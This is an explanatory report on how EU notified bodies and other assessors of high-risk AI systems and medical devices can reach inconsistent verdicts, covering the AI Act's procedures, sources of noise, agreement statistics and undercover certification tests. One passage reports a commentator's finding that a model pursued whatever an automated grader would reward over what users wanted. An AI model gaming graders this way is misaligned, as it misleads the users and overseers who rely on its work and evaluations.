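# Inconsistent verdicts by decentralized assessors of AI systems: effects on safety, assessor shopping and trust

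## Who checks AI systems before they are sold in the EU, and what is a split verdict?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to show that "high-risk" AI systems meet legal requirements before putting them on the market. Companies check some of these systems themselves but must hire an outside assessor for others. The EU leaves this outside assessment largely to many separate, mostly private organisations that national authorities approve. Two of these organisations can assess the same system and disagree. A pass from either one is enough to sell the system throughout the EU, so the disagreement matters for safety. It also affects which assessor a company hires and how far a certificate can be trusted.

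Outside assessors have barely started work under the AI Act, so most of what is known about disagreement between European assessors comes from two older systems: the bodies that certify medical devices and the national agencies that license medicines.

### From notifying authority to CE marking

Four legal terms recur in this report, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text of the Act, contains their current definitions. The provider is the company or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Conformity assessment is the process of demonstrating whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover areas such as risk management, training data, human oversight and accuracy. A notified body is an organisation officially permitted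 to carry out conformity assessments of other people's products. The notifying authority is the national authority that vets notified bodies and monitors them afterwards.

An organisation that wants to assess AI systems applies to the notifying authority in its own member state, which examines its competence and independence. Much of the evidence often comes from accreditation, in which a national body attests that the applicant meets an international standard for assessors. According to *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), neither the EU nor the member states have decided which standard applies to the Act's own assessment procedure, though the European network of accreditation bodies prefers the one for organisations that certify products.

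If the applicant passes, the authority notifies the European Commission and the other member states. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, describes this step in *Notification* as official confirmation that the authority has verified the body. The notification also uses codes to specify what the body may assess. For example, there is one code for emotion recognition systems and another for machine learning that processes images and video.

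A provider may choose any notified body whose scope covers its system, in any member state. The body examines the technical documentation and the provider's quality management system, which is the set of procedures the company uses to control design, testing and later monitoring. If it is satisfied, the body issues a certificate. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking and can sell the system in all 27 member states. No other country reassesses the system before sale, although national market surveillance authorities can investigate it later and order it off the market.

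In a self-assessment, the provider checks its own documentation and quality management system against the requirements, without a notified body. It then signs the same kind of declaration and affixes the same CE marking. Buyers can see the difference from the identification number beside the marking, which appears only when a notified body took part.

The number of bodies designated under the AI Act so far is uncertain, but it can hardly be large. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act, counted nine states out of 27 that had named both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority by 17 June 2026. Twelve had partly done so and six had named neither. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, argued in 2026 that designation could begin only after further implementing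 measures, perhaps in early 2027. Taylor (2025) reported in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB had already warned of a shortage of assessors for AI devices. Team-NB's members would benefit from easier designation, so its forecast may be too pessimistic. But the forecast is consistent with the Institute's count, because a state without a notifying authority cannot designate any bodies.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

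An AI system can fall into the high-risk category in two ways, and these largely determine who checks it.

The first is through a product. Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws, and its Section A covers goods such as medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is such a product, or a safety component of one, and the law for that product requires an outside assessment. The provider then follows the assessment procedure in that law, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. A company selling diagnostic software would normally deal with one notified body for both sets of rules.

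The second way is through use. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. Of these, only biometrics can involve a notified body. The provider of a biometric system may choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European technical standards that give products following them a presumption of compliance) or common specifications, the Commission's substitute for them. If standards are missing, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. Separate rules govern biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. Providers assess all other Annex III systems themselves, so software that ranks job applicants or marks exams will reach the market without being checked by an outside assessor. If a system falls under both annexes, the product law's procedure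 applies.

| Kind of AI system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| In a Section A product whose law requires outside assessment | Notified body, within the product's own procedure; some product laws let a manufacturer that follows harmonised standards do it alone | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric, standards fully applied | Provider or notified body, at the provider's choice | 2 December 2027 |
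| Biometric, standards missing or partly applied | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Any other Annex III use | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| In machinery | As machinery law provides | 2 August 2028 |

The dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The original Act would have applied most of these rules from August 2026, but Parliament and the Council postponed them because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. Systems on the market before the relevant date can generally stay there without assessment until their design changes significantly, so assessors will at first see mostly new products.

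Standards matter because they determine whether self-assessment is available. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that the first harmonised standard appeared only in October 2026. That standard covers quality management in the provider's organisation, and there is still no harmonised standard for the requirements on the AI system itself. If there were still none on 2 December 2027, and the Commission had adopted no common specifications, every provider of a biometric system for private customers would need a notified body. The lack of standards would also affect some products. Certain product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards, but the amended Act keeps that option only for manufacturers that have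 also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

To avoid a bottleneck, the European Parliament and Council allowed notified bodies that already work under a Section A product law to assess AI as well, provided the authority that approved them has already checked them against the AI Act's main rules on independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act itself by 28 January 2028. The regulation's preamble limits this temporary power to 18 months from 27 July 2026, but the operative article sets only the deadline for applying. Under the preamble's limit, the power would lapse half a year before the rules for AI in products start to apply, and a body still waiting for its designation in spring 2028 could not rely on it.

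This arrangement no longer covers machinery. The legislators moved it to Section B of Annex I, where vehicles already were, and most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products in that section. The Commission must instead write equivalent AI requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. Something similar may happen to medical devices. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned that a pending reform of device law could take devices out of the AI Act. On 3 December 2026, the day the European Parliament's health committee voted on that reform, the association again warned that exemptions from the Act could create new risks for patients. It represents companies that sell assessments, so its view of the risk calls for some caution. However, the exemption would remove from the AI Act the sector with the most experienced assessors.

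Jacobs and colleagues object to borrowing procedures from product law at all. Product laws require outside assessment on the basis of older, mostly physical dangers, so whether a product contains AI may have little bearing on whether anyone independent checks it. Their clearest example is a medical device made to order for a particular patient. Such a device can belong to the highest risk class, and if it is software it may inform life-or-death decisions, yet device law requires a notified body only if the device is an implant. Without that requirement, the AI in the device does not count as high-risk either. All four work for Germany's accreditation body and so have a professional stake in outside assessment, but their point about made-to-order devices follows from the wording of the two laws. They also criticized several product procedures for involving no audit of the quality management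 system, but the July 2026 amendments add one wherever a system goes through a Section A assessment.

### What counts as a split verdict

A split verdict occurs when two assessors reach different conclusions about the same product on essentially the same evidence. A disagreement is not a split verdict if the provider retrained the model between the two assessments, because the assessors judged different products. Nor is it one if the second assessor received a large new clinical study, because that assessor had different evidence, which may explain its different conclusion.

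In the simplest split verdict, one assessor passes a system and the other refuses it. If the system either meets the requirements or does not, one assessor has made a mistake, either a false pass (approving a system that falls short) or a false refusal (rejecting one that complies). The split alone does not show which. The requirement may also be loose enough that both verdicts are defensible, in which case the law leaves the decision to whichever assessor the provider hired.

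Much disagreement does not take this form. For example, four notified bodies might all eventually approve software that marks suspected tumours on breast scans. The first certifies it without restriction. The second attaches a condition, such as a yearly report on missed cancers. The third approves it only to assist radiologists, not to replace one of the two who would otherwise read each scan. The fourth requires a new study in several hospitals before it will decide. A table of outcomes would show four matching approvals, but the differences would matter to patients, hospitals and the provider.

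The AI Act allows each of these. A certificate may carry conditions for its validity. Providers define the intended purpose of their systems, and an assessor that doubts one use can press for a narrower description before it signs. A notified body may also demand further evidence or tests if it finds the file unconvincing. Assessors can also differ in how long they take, even when they ask the same questions and give the same answer. For a small company with one product, a review that takes a year longer can have much the same effect as a refusal, and patients who would have benefited from the product go without it in the meantime.

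These forms are harder to count than refusals, and one can turn into another. An assessor may seldom refuse an application because it is lenient, or because its questions are so demanding that weak applicants withdraw before it decides. Refusal rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### One approval, or every country's agreement

Under the AI Act, as under medical device law, one approval is enough. The provider hires a single notified body and must declare that it has not lodged the same application with another. A second verdict on the same system is therefore rare. Nobody consults a stricter body in another country that would have refused approval, and that body has no power to object to the first body's certificate. The same applies to the few systems whose assessment is formally the responsibility of the AI Office, a part of the Commission, because the Office must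 delegate the work to notified bodies.

National medicines agencies work on the opposite principle. A company that wants to sell an ordinary medicine in several countries asks one of them to act as reference member state, and that country's agency writes the first assessment. The agencies of the other countries concerned then have 90 days to accept it or object. Under the EU directive on medicines, an agency may object only if it sees a potential serious risk to public health. A coordination group of national agencies then has 60 days to settle the objection. If it fails, the dispute is referred to a joint committee at the European Medicines Agency, which gives an opinion, and the Commission then makes a decision that binds every country involved. The newest kinds of medicine mostly go through a separate central procedure at the European Medicines Agency.

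When notified bodies disagree, the lenient view can therefore prevail across the whole EU without anyone noticing that a stricter one existed. Among medicines agencies, a stricter view at least halts the procedure until someone has examined it, and the more likely harm is a delay to a good medicine.

The records also differ. Each objection from a medicines agency concerns a known product and a shared file, and comes with reasons. This is about as close as regulation gets to having several experts judge the same case, so medicines are the better place to learn how often trained assessors disagree, and about what. Objections probably undercount disagreements, though. Agencies read the first assessment before they form their own view, which must sway some of them towards it, and an agency whose doubts fall short of a serious risk has no ground for objecting.

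Medical devices offer few direct comparisons of that kind, so researchers rely on indirect signs, such as how long different bodies take to review a device or what inspectors find when they visit. But device assessors are businesses paid by the companies they assess, and their certificates hold throughout the EU, as will be the case for notified bodies under the AI Act. Evidence about how device companies and assessors behave should therefore apply fairly directly to AI. Rates of disagreement between medicines agencies apply less well, because those agencies have had decades to settle what a good clinical trial looks like, and nobody has yet settled the equivalent for most AI systems.

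## Why can two assessors reach different verdicts on the same AI system?

Assessors would sometimes disagree about any product, just as doctors, judges and insurance underwriters often disagree about identical cases. AI gives assessors more reasons to disagree, because the legal requirements are loosely worded and a system's results can depend heavily on how they test it.

### Three sources of variation

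Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this kind of disagreement noise in their book *Noise* (2021). Sibony defined it in a McKinsey Quarterly interview as "unwanted variability in professional judgments". He pointed out that if two doctors give a patient different diagnoses, at least one of them must be wrong. In the same interview, Kahneman distinguished noise from bias, which is the average error. If every notified body in Europe overlooked the same weakness in a system, their verdicts would agree but would be biased.

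The book separates three sources of noise. One is level noise, a difference in overall strictness. *How noisy is your company*, in the magazine strategy+business, gives the example of judges, some of whom hand down longer sentences for bank robbery than others. Similarly, one notified body might refuse a quarter of its applications while another refuses a tenth of very similar ones. Strictness may come from an assessor's attitude to risk or its dependence on clients' fees.

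Pattern noise arises when assessors react differently to particular cases, as when underwriters quote different prices for the same insurance policy. Two notified bodies could refuse the same number of AI systems but different ones. For example, a body with many security engineers may object to weak protection against hacking, while one with many statisticians may object to gaps in the training data.

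Two assessors of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in November 2026, reached different but compatible verdicts because each relied on behaviour that the other largely left aside. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored the model's alignment, roughly how well its behaviour matches what people intend, at 37.6%, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which the model asked permission before acting and did not leak personal data. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported that score but judged the model "pretty misaligned". He gave more weight to its habit of pursuing whatever an automated grader would reward, even when the user wanted something else.

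Occasion noise is variation in one assessor's judgments. A radiologist may read the same mammogram differently on different days, and a reviewer who has just dealt with a serious accident may ask for a test that she would have waived a month earlier.

In the book, occasion noise counts as part of pattern noise, and total noise is the square root of the sum of the squares of level noise and pattern noise. Suppose assessors score systems out of 100, and the standard deviation is 6 points for level noise and 8 for pattern noise. Total noise is then √(6² + 8²) = 10 points. Making every assessor equally strict would remove the level noise, but this would reduce total noise only to 8 points.

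### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two assessors give the same verdict. Suppose that assessors A and B each examine the same 100 AI systems, with these results:

| | B passes | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| A refuses | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 80 of 100 systems, so their raw agreement is 80%. However, each passes 80% of systems, and two assessors who did that at random would agree 68% of the time, because both would pass a system 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would refuse it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

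Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here that is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The agreement between A and B is therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect, which sounds much less reassuring than 80%.

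Raw agreement overstates assessors' consistency most when nearly all systems pass. Two assessors who each passed 95% of systems at random would agree 90.5% of the time, with a kappa of zero. The refusals are more informative. In the table, at least one assessor refused 30 systems, but both refused only 10 of them. A provider whose system had failed with one assessor would have had an even chance of passing with the other.

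Kappa has a weakness too, because a few split verdicts lower it sharply when refusals are rare. If both assessors passed 90 systems, both refused 2, and each refused 4 that the other passed, raw agreement would rise to 92% but kappa would fall to 0.29. Anyone who reports kappa should therefore also publish the full table.

The table also helps separate the sources of noise. A and B have the same pass rate, so neither is stricter, and their 20 disagreements must come from pattern or occasion noise. If B had refused all 20 disputed systems, A would have passed 90 and B only 70. Kappa would be slightly higher, at 0.41, but the most likely explanation would be that B is stricter. Someone would have to give the same assessor the same file twice to isolate occasion noise.

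Ordinary certification will not produce such a table because each system goes to a single notified body. Researchers would have to run an experiment in which several bodies assess the same file, much as they have already done with people who classify AI systems under the Act.

### Open wording and missing standards

Much of the AI Act leaves room for judgement. A high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Its training data must be "sufficiently representative", and the risk that remains after the provider's precautions must be "acceptable". The wording is broad because the same articles apply to software that marks exams and software that helps to diagnose cancer, and no single error rate would suit both. But this means two competent assessors can interpret "appropriate" differently without either misreading the law.

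Assessors must also judge how much to expect of a provider given its size. A provider's quality management system must be proportionate to the size of its organisation, yet rigorous enough to ensure that its AI systems comply. The amended Act also lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, submit simplified technical documentation on a form that notified bodies must accept. One body may find a start-up's completed form convincing, while another may use its power to demand further evidence, making the review longer and more expensive.

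Harmonised standards should narrow these differences by turning general requirements into specific tests and procedures. By October 2026, European Parliament Research could list only one such standard, on quality management. It helps an assessor check how a company organises its testing, but it does not specify how accurate the company's face recognition must be.

More standards will help with some requirements more than others. A committee can specify how to measure an error rate, but Jacobs and colleagues note a continuing dispute over how far fundamental-rights requirements can be translated into technical ones. A standard might prescribe a method for comparing error rates between ethnic groups and still leave assessors to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

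In the preamble to the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council link timely standards and guidance to a lower risk of "divergent interpretation". But one of their changes could increase variation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a common template for providers' plans to monitor their systems after sale. The amended Act replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can tailor their plans. Assessors will therefore have to judge a wider variety of plans.

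### Test data, metrics and thresholds

Suppose a company sells software that identifies people from camera images. It correctly identifies 98% of people in one ethnic group and 88% in another. The first assessor uses 10,000 test images, 9,000 of them from the first group, and finds overall accuracy of 97%. The second uses equal numbers from each group and finds 93%. If both require 95%, the first passes the software and the second fails it. A third assessor who used the first one's images but required 95% accuracy within each group would also fail it.

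The Act does not specify which of these approaches to use. It requires testing against metrics and thresholds that are defined in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose, but it gives no figures. The first assessor might argue that its images are typical of the software's future users, and the second might reply that the average hides errors that fall on a minority.

Even when the tasks and scoring are identical, the software around a model can change the result. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. According to figures Mowshowitz quoted from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November 2026 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup. An assessor with a pass mark of 80% would have passed the model with the first setup and failed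 it with the second.

The main difference between the two setups was memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes them in a test of the model's predecessor. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one.

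The setup also changed how much the model's reasoning setting affected its score. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed the model, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points higher on the adapted setup with reasoning set to "none" than on the standard setup with maximum reasoning.

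In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 38.3% on the public games with the same two memory features turned on, up from 13.3% without them. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests later found large gaps as well.

Both setups are defensible. ARC Prize had replied to OpenAI that standard settings keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports both results, because the standard setup compares models under identical conditions and the adapted one measures what a model can do with its developer's own tools. For a certificate, the setup closest to the product on sale seems better. That setup is harder to identify when customers can connect the system to their own software. A cautious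 assessor might then test the least favourable configuration it expects customers to use.

ARC-AGI-3 is not a safety test, and its long games reward memory. A similar gap is quite plausible for AI agents that carry out long tasks, but it would probably be much smaller for a system that classifies one image at a time.

### Access, chance and new versions

Assessors may also examine a system in different depth. Under Annex VII of the Act, which governs assessment by notified bodies, a body can obtain the training and test data if it needs them. It can examine the model, including its parameters, only if other reasonable methods have proved insufficient and it gives reasons for its request. One body may decide that the documents and test results are enough, while another asks to examine the model and finds a fault that the tests missed.

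Sometimes the provider cannot supply that access alone, because its product runs on another company's model. The two companies must then agree in writing on what information and technical access the supplier will give, though suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt. What an assessor can inspect may therefore depend partly on a contract it did not sign. Even ARC Prize, which published detailed results for GPT-6 Astra, could not see the reasoning that the adapted setup preserved.

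Two assessors can also reach different verdicts by chance, because they will rarely use the same test cases and many AI systems, particularly those built on language models, can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a rule allows errors in no more than 5% of cases and a system makes errors in 4%, so it complies. If each assessor tests the system on its own random sample of 200 cases and passes it with 10 errors or fewer, each has an 18% chance of rejecting it. The two would reach different verdicts about 30% of the time, even though neither had made a mistake in method. With 2,000 cases each and the same 5% limit, they would disagree about 2% of the time.

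This resembles occasion noise, but the variation comes from the system and the sample, so better training for assessors would not remove it. Larger samples and repeated runs would, but they are expensive. A single run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings.

Finally, the system may change between assessments. ARC Prize's *Results* lists releases of GPT-6 on 2 September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.2 on 17 November. Two assessors who began work a month apart on a product built on OpenAI's latest model could have tested different models under the same product name. Unless both recorded the exact version, outsiders could mistake differing verdicts for a disagreement about the same system. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, but for systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider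 planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

### Different procedures for different products

Two assessors may also examine different things because the law gives them different procedures. Jacobs and colleagues mapped the options under each law for AI in Section A products. Most are built from standard modules. In one, the assessor examines the design of a product type, in another it checks a single finished unit, and in a third it approves the manufacturer's whole quality system.

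Manufacturers can often choose how their product is assessed. Makers of some pleasure boats have six options, all involving an outside assessor. The maker of a medical device in the highest risk class can usually choose either a review of its quality management system and technical documentation or an examination of the device type combined with checks on the products it makes.

Several of these modules do not require a quality management audit. Jacobs and colleagues consider this a serious gap for AI, because a single inspection cannot show how an opaque model will behave in every situation or how a system that keeps learning will change. The assessor also needs to know how the company detects and handles unexpected behaviour. Under the original AI Act, two bodies could both have followed the law even if one examined the company's procedures and its product while the other examined only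 the product.

The July 2026 amendments closed most of that gap by adding an audit. The Commission had also proposed deleting the rule that made notified bodies examine the AI system's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would create the opposite problem, since some product laws would then have let a body approve the company's procedures without testing the AI. The European Parliament and Council kept the rule, so a notified body must now examine both the procedures and the AI system.

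The procedures for the rest of the product still vary, and they may affect what an assessor learns about the AI inside it. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must also specify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so that particular AI Act requirements can be limited for those products. Assessors of toys and medical devices might then apply different rules to similar software.

Assessors' own qualifications also vary. For most procedures, the European network of accreditation bodies prefers the standard for product certifiers. For some that centre on the manufacturer's quality system, it prefers the standard for management-system auditors, supplemented by requirements on product knowledge, and for a few others it prefers the standard for inspection bodies. Jacobs and colleagues checked each combination and concluded that assessors would be competent to examine both the AI and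 the organisation behind it wherever the Act requires an outside assessment. But they were judging minimum competence, and a body that has mainly audited management systems may still notice different faults from one that has mainly tested products, which would be a form of pattern noise.

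## How much do medical device notified bodies differ?

Europe's medical device notified bodies differ in how long they take, how many applications they consider complete and how often they attach conditions to a certificate. It is much less clear how much their verdicts on the same device would differ, because no published study seems to have given several of them the same complete file and compared the results. The evidence comes from two undercover tests by journalists, surveys in which the bodies report on themselves, and a few studies of certificates and files.

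### What a notified body examines

EU law sorts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in rising order of risk. For a class III device such as an artificial hip, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews the technical file, which covers the design, the risk analysis and tests such as those for sterility. It also assesses the clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer argues from clinical data that the device is safe and works as intended.

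Holborow (2024), in a presentation for the British notified body BSI, explains that the manufacturer must plan this evaluation and then identify and appraise all the clinical evidence, both favourable and unfavourable. Because the notified body can send the manufacturer's staff several rounds of questions, an assessor's first reaction to a file does not reliably predict the final verdict.

Notified bodies mostly judge documents and procedures. In her thesis, *A qualitative study exploring policy-amenable factors influencing medical device-related patient safety*, Harkin (2024) stresses that they check that the paperwork and the quality system are adequate and do not approve the device as such. The law also keeps the data confidential, so outsiders can rarely read and judge a file themselves. This is one reason journalists resorted to inventing devices.

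### The fictitious hip implant

In 2012, soon after the scandal over PIP breast implants, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer. They offered notified bodies an all-metal hip implant that existed only on paper. Experts had modelled its design on a real implant that had been recalled over safety in 2010, so it had known flaws that a careful assessor could find. The reporters approached 14 of the 78 bodies that then certified devices.

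The process went furthest in Slovakia. *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), reports that staff of the notified body EVPU told the reporters on hidden camera that its "price is good" and its work "very fast". EVPU later provisionally approved the design. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* mentions a second provisional approval, in the Czech Republic, where a notified body's representative said they were on the side of manufacturers, not patients. It also says that the body's fee depended on whether the product passed.

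Other conversations did not lead to an assessment. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a meeting in Seoul with a company called ITC in Asia, whose president said it was the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. The company's staff gave what Cohen calls a sales pitch that they could effectively guarantee the hip access to the European market.

Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* summarises what the Telegraph reported about five bodies:

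| Body | What its staff reportedly told the reporters | Its reply to the newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| SGS, Budapest office | How to market a Chinese-made hip as European | A technical review would have found the faults and denied the hip a CE marking |
| EVPU, Slovakia | How easily the company could set up a British representative and relabel the product | Declined to comment |
| ITC, Czech Republic | Similar advice to EVPU's | It complied with the law |
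| Two Turkish bodies | They would loosen requirements to speed up approval | None reported |

Most of this evidence concerns how the bodies sold their services. Only the provisional approvals directly show how they judged a device, and neither was a certificate. The reporters' company had no factory, so it would presumably have failed any audit of its production. Still, an assessor should notice during the design review that a design is much like one involved in a recall. EVPU's approval is good evidence that at least one body could miss such a problem, or leave it for later.

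The test cannot show how common such failures were. The reporters chose whom to approach, and newspapers have more reason to print damaging conversations than uneventful ones. Even if the reporters had picked the 14 bodies at random and all 14 had reviewed the file, two provisional approvals would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 40% among the 78. At least one of the 14, SGS, had not reached a technical review. The test also did not establish a split verdict, because that would require another body to have examined the hip and refused it, and SGS said only that it would have done so.

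### The fruit netting

Two years later the Dutch consumer programme Radar tried something similar with a net for mandarins. The journalist Jet Schouten presented it as a surgical mesh for women with pelvic organ prolapse, made by a fictitious company, IsolveMedical. Carl Heneghan, professor of evidence-based medicine at Oxford, wrote a report on its supposed advantages, which The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?* describes as a fake literature review. According to the Wisbech Standard, a local British newspaper, the footage shows staff of the notified body TÜV Austria examining the report and then saying they could foresee "no problem" with a CE marking.

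TÜV Austria gave a very different account in its *Rectificatie televisie-uitzending 'Radar'* (2014). It said that its staff had raised 14 objections to the file and handed over a written list during the filmed meeting. The risk management file was missing, as was the document showing that the mesh met the law's essential requirements. The clinical evaluation was too poor for a medical expert to start reviewing it. TÜV Austria had quoted for at least 80 hours of work on a full assessment, including on-site audits, but IsolveMedical never commissioned one. IsolveMedical also never supplied a sample of the mesh, despite several requests.

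The two accounts are compatible. An assessor may list 14 faults and still see "no problem" if he expects the client to correct them. TÜV Austria's expert said in the broadcast that most but not all of the faults were errors of form. A dishonest company could have written the missing documents. The outcome after that is unknown, because a medical expert had not yet read the file and nobody had inspected the product or the factory.

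Radar also broadcast a remark by the same expert that only one product file in 250 had failed. TÜV Austria explained that manufacturers regularly correct faults until they pass, and that the one failure was a company that no longer wanted to continue. This explanation is more informative about certification than the netting case, because a body that works this way will refuse almost nobody, however thorough or superficial its questions are.

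TÜV Austria named four bodies that Radar's team had visited: BSI, Eurofin, Kiwa Meyer and itself. But the four bodies did not all assess the same file. In a reply that the programme published as *Reactie*, BSI said that the hidden-camera footage came from a three-day training course for manufacturers and that Radar had used less than three minutes of it. The test therefore documents one body's preliminary reaction to a very incomplete file and gives no basis for comparing that body with the other three.

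BSI said in its reply that manufacturers transferring to it from other notified bodies had made it aware of the "variable application of the requirements by a few Notified Bodies". BSI competes with the bodies it was criticising but, unlike most outside critics, it had also taken over some of their clients.

### The surveys of notified bodies

The European Commission has paid for regular surveys of all notified bodies for devices. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives results up to 30 June 2025 from all 51 bodies. Fifty certify devices under the Medical Device Regulation, which replaced the older directives in May 2021, and 17 certify diagnostic tests under a related regulation.

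Since their designation, the 50 bodies had received 29,439 applications and signed 19,455 contracts with manufacturers. They had issued 9,929 certificates for quality management systems and 5,121 for products, including renewals and changes. They had refused 817 applications, or 2.8%. For diagnostic tests, there were 31 refusals out of 3,011 applications, or 1%. These percentages understate how often a decision goes against the manufacturer, because many applications were still awaiting a decision and others had been withdrawn.

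The refusal count is unreliable. The same presentation gives 1,115 refusals in a comparison over time and 701 in a breakdown by reason. The published running total also fell from 570 to 421 between August and October 2024, although a running total should never fall. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how some bodies counted.

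The gap between 817 and 1,115 refusals may reflect a large difference between bodies. The study team says that the comparison over time now includes past figures from one body that earlier editions left out. Earlier rounds show a similar gap. The count for August 2024 was 570 in the old edition and is 842 in the new one. If that one body explains the whole gap in June 2025, it made about 300 refusals, more than a quarter of the total. It might be exceptionally strict, attract exceptionally weak applicants, or record as refusals what other bodies record as withdrawals.

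Most of the stated reasons for refusal have little to do with whether a device is safe. Of the 701 refusals, bodies said the device was outside the scope of their designation in 168 cases and the application was incomplete in 96. In 85 cases, the manufacturer had put the device in the wrong risk class or misjudged whether it was a medical device. In another 23, the body lacked the resources for the application, and in 21 the manufacturer had chosen the wrong assessment procedure. Another 73 were classed as "other", which included unmet requirements but also clients who had stopped replying. These add up to 466, so at least 235 refusals have no stated reason.

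The survey shows more variation in time than in outcomes. The bodies reported how long they usually need between signing the contract and issuing a new certificate:

| Time to certificate | Quality system only (45 bodies) | Quality system and product (37 bodies) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6–12 months | 29% | 0% |
| 13–18 months | 62% | 62% |
| 19–24 months | 4% | 30% |
| Over 24 months | 2% | 8% |

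A manufacturer that needs both certificates might therefore wait just over a year with one body and more than two years with another. On average, the bodies estimated that files spent 44% of the time with them and 56% with the manufacturer, but estimates of their own share ranged from 20% to 90%. Forty-four of the 50 bodies also said that manufacturers ask to submit technical files later than agreed.

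Notified bodies also differed in how complete they found incoming applications. Fourteen said that fewer than a quarter of submissions arrived with all the necessary documents, while 19 said that more than half did. Either some bodies have much better prepared clients or the bodies define a complete file differently. Readers cannot tell which from the survey, because the study team publishes only totals and counts of unnamed bodies. For example, the results show that three bodies usually take more than two years, but not which three or whether they also ask for the most evidence.

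### Why refusal rates do not measure strictness

Publishing refusal rates for each body would help less than one might expect. Suppose that bodies A and B are equally strict. Each refuses 80% of the devices that fall short of the requirements and, by mistake, 5% of those that comply. If 10% of A's applicants fall short and 30% of B's do, the refusal rates are:

A: 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 5% = 12.5%

B: 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 5% = 27.5%

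B looks more than twice as strict as A, although both would treat any given device the same way. It is more worrying that refusal rates can also hide a real difference. Suppose that body C has the same applicants as B but catches only 30% of the devices that fall short. Its refusal rate is 0.30 × 30% + 0.70 × 5% = 12.5%, the same as A's. A regulator comparing refusal rates would see no difference between A, which misses 20% of the devices that fall short, and C, which misses 70%.

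Notified bodies have different clients. In the 2025 survey, 22 of the 50 bodies said more than 90% of their clients were small or medium-sized companies, while two said fewer than half were. Bodies are also designated to assess different kinds of device, and some were so new that they had not yet issued a product certificate. Manufacturers with weak files may seek out a body with a lenient reputation, which would raise that body's refusal rate and make it look stricter than it is.

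Fairer comparisons would adjust for device type, risk class and the manufacturer's experience. They would still leave out what matters most, the quality of the submitted file, because only an assessor has seen it.

### Conditions and clinical evidence

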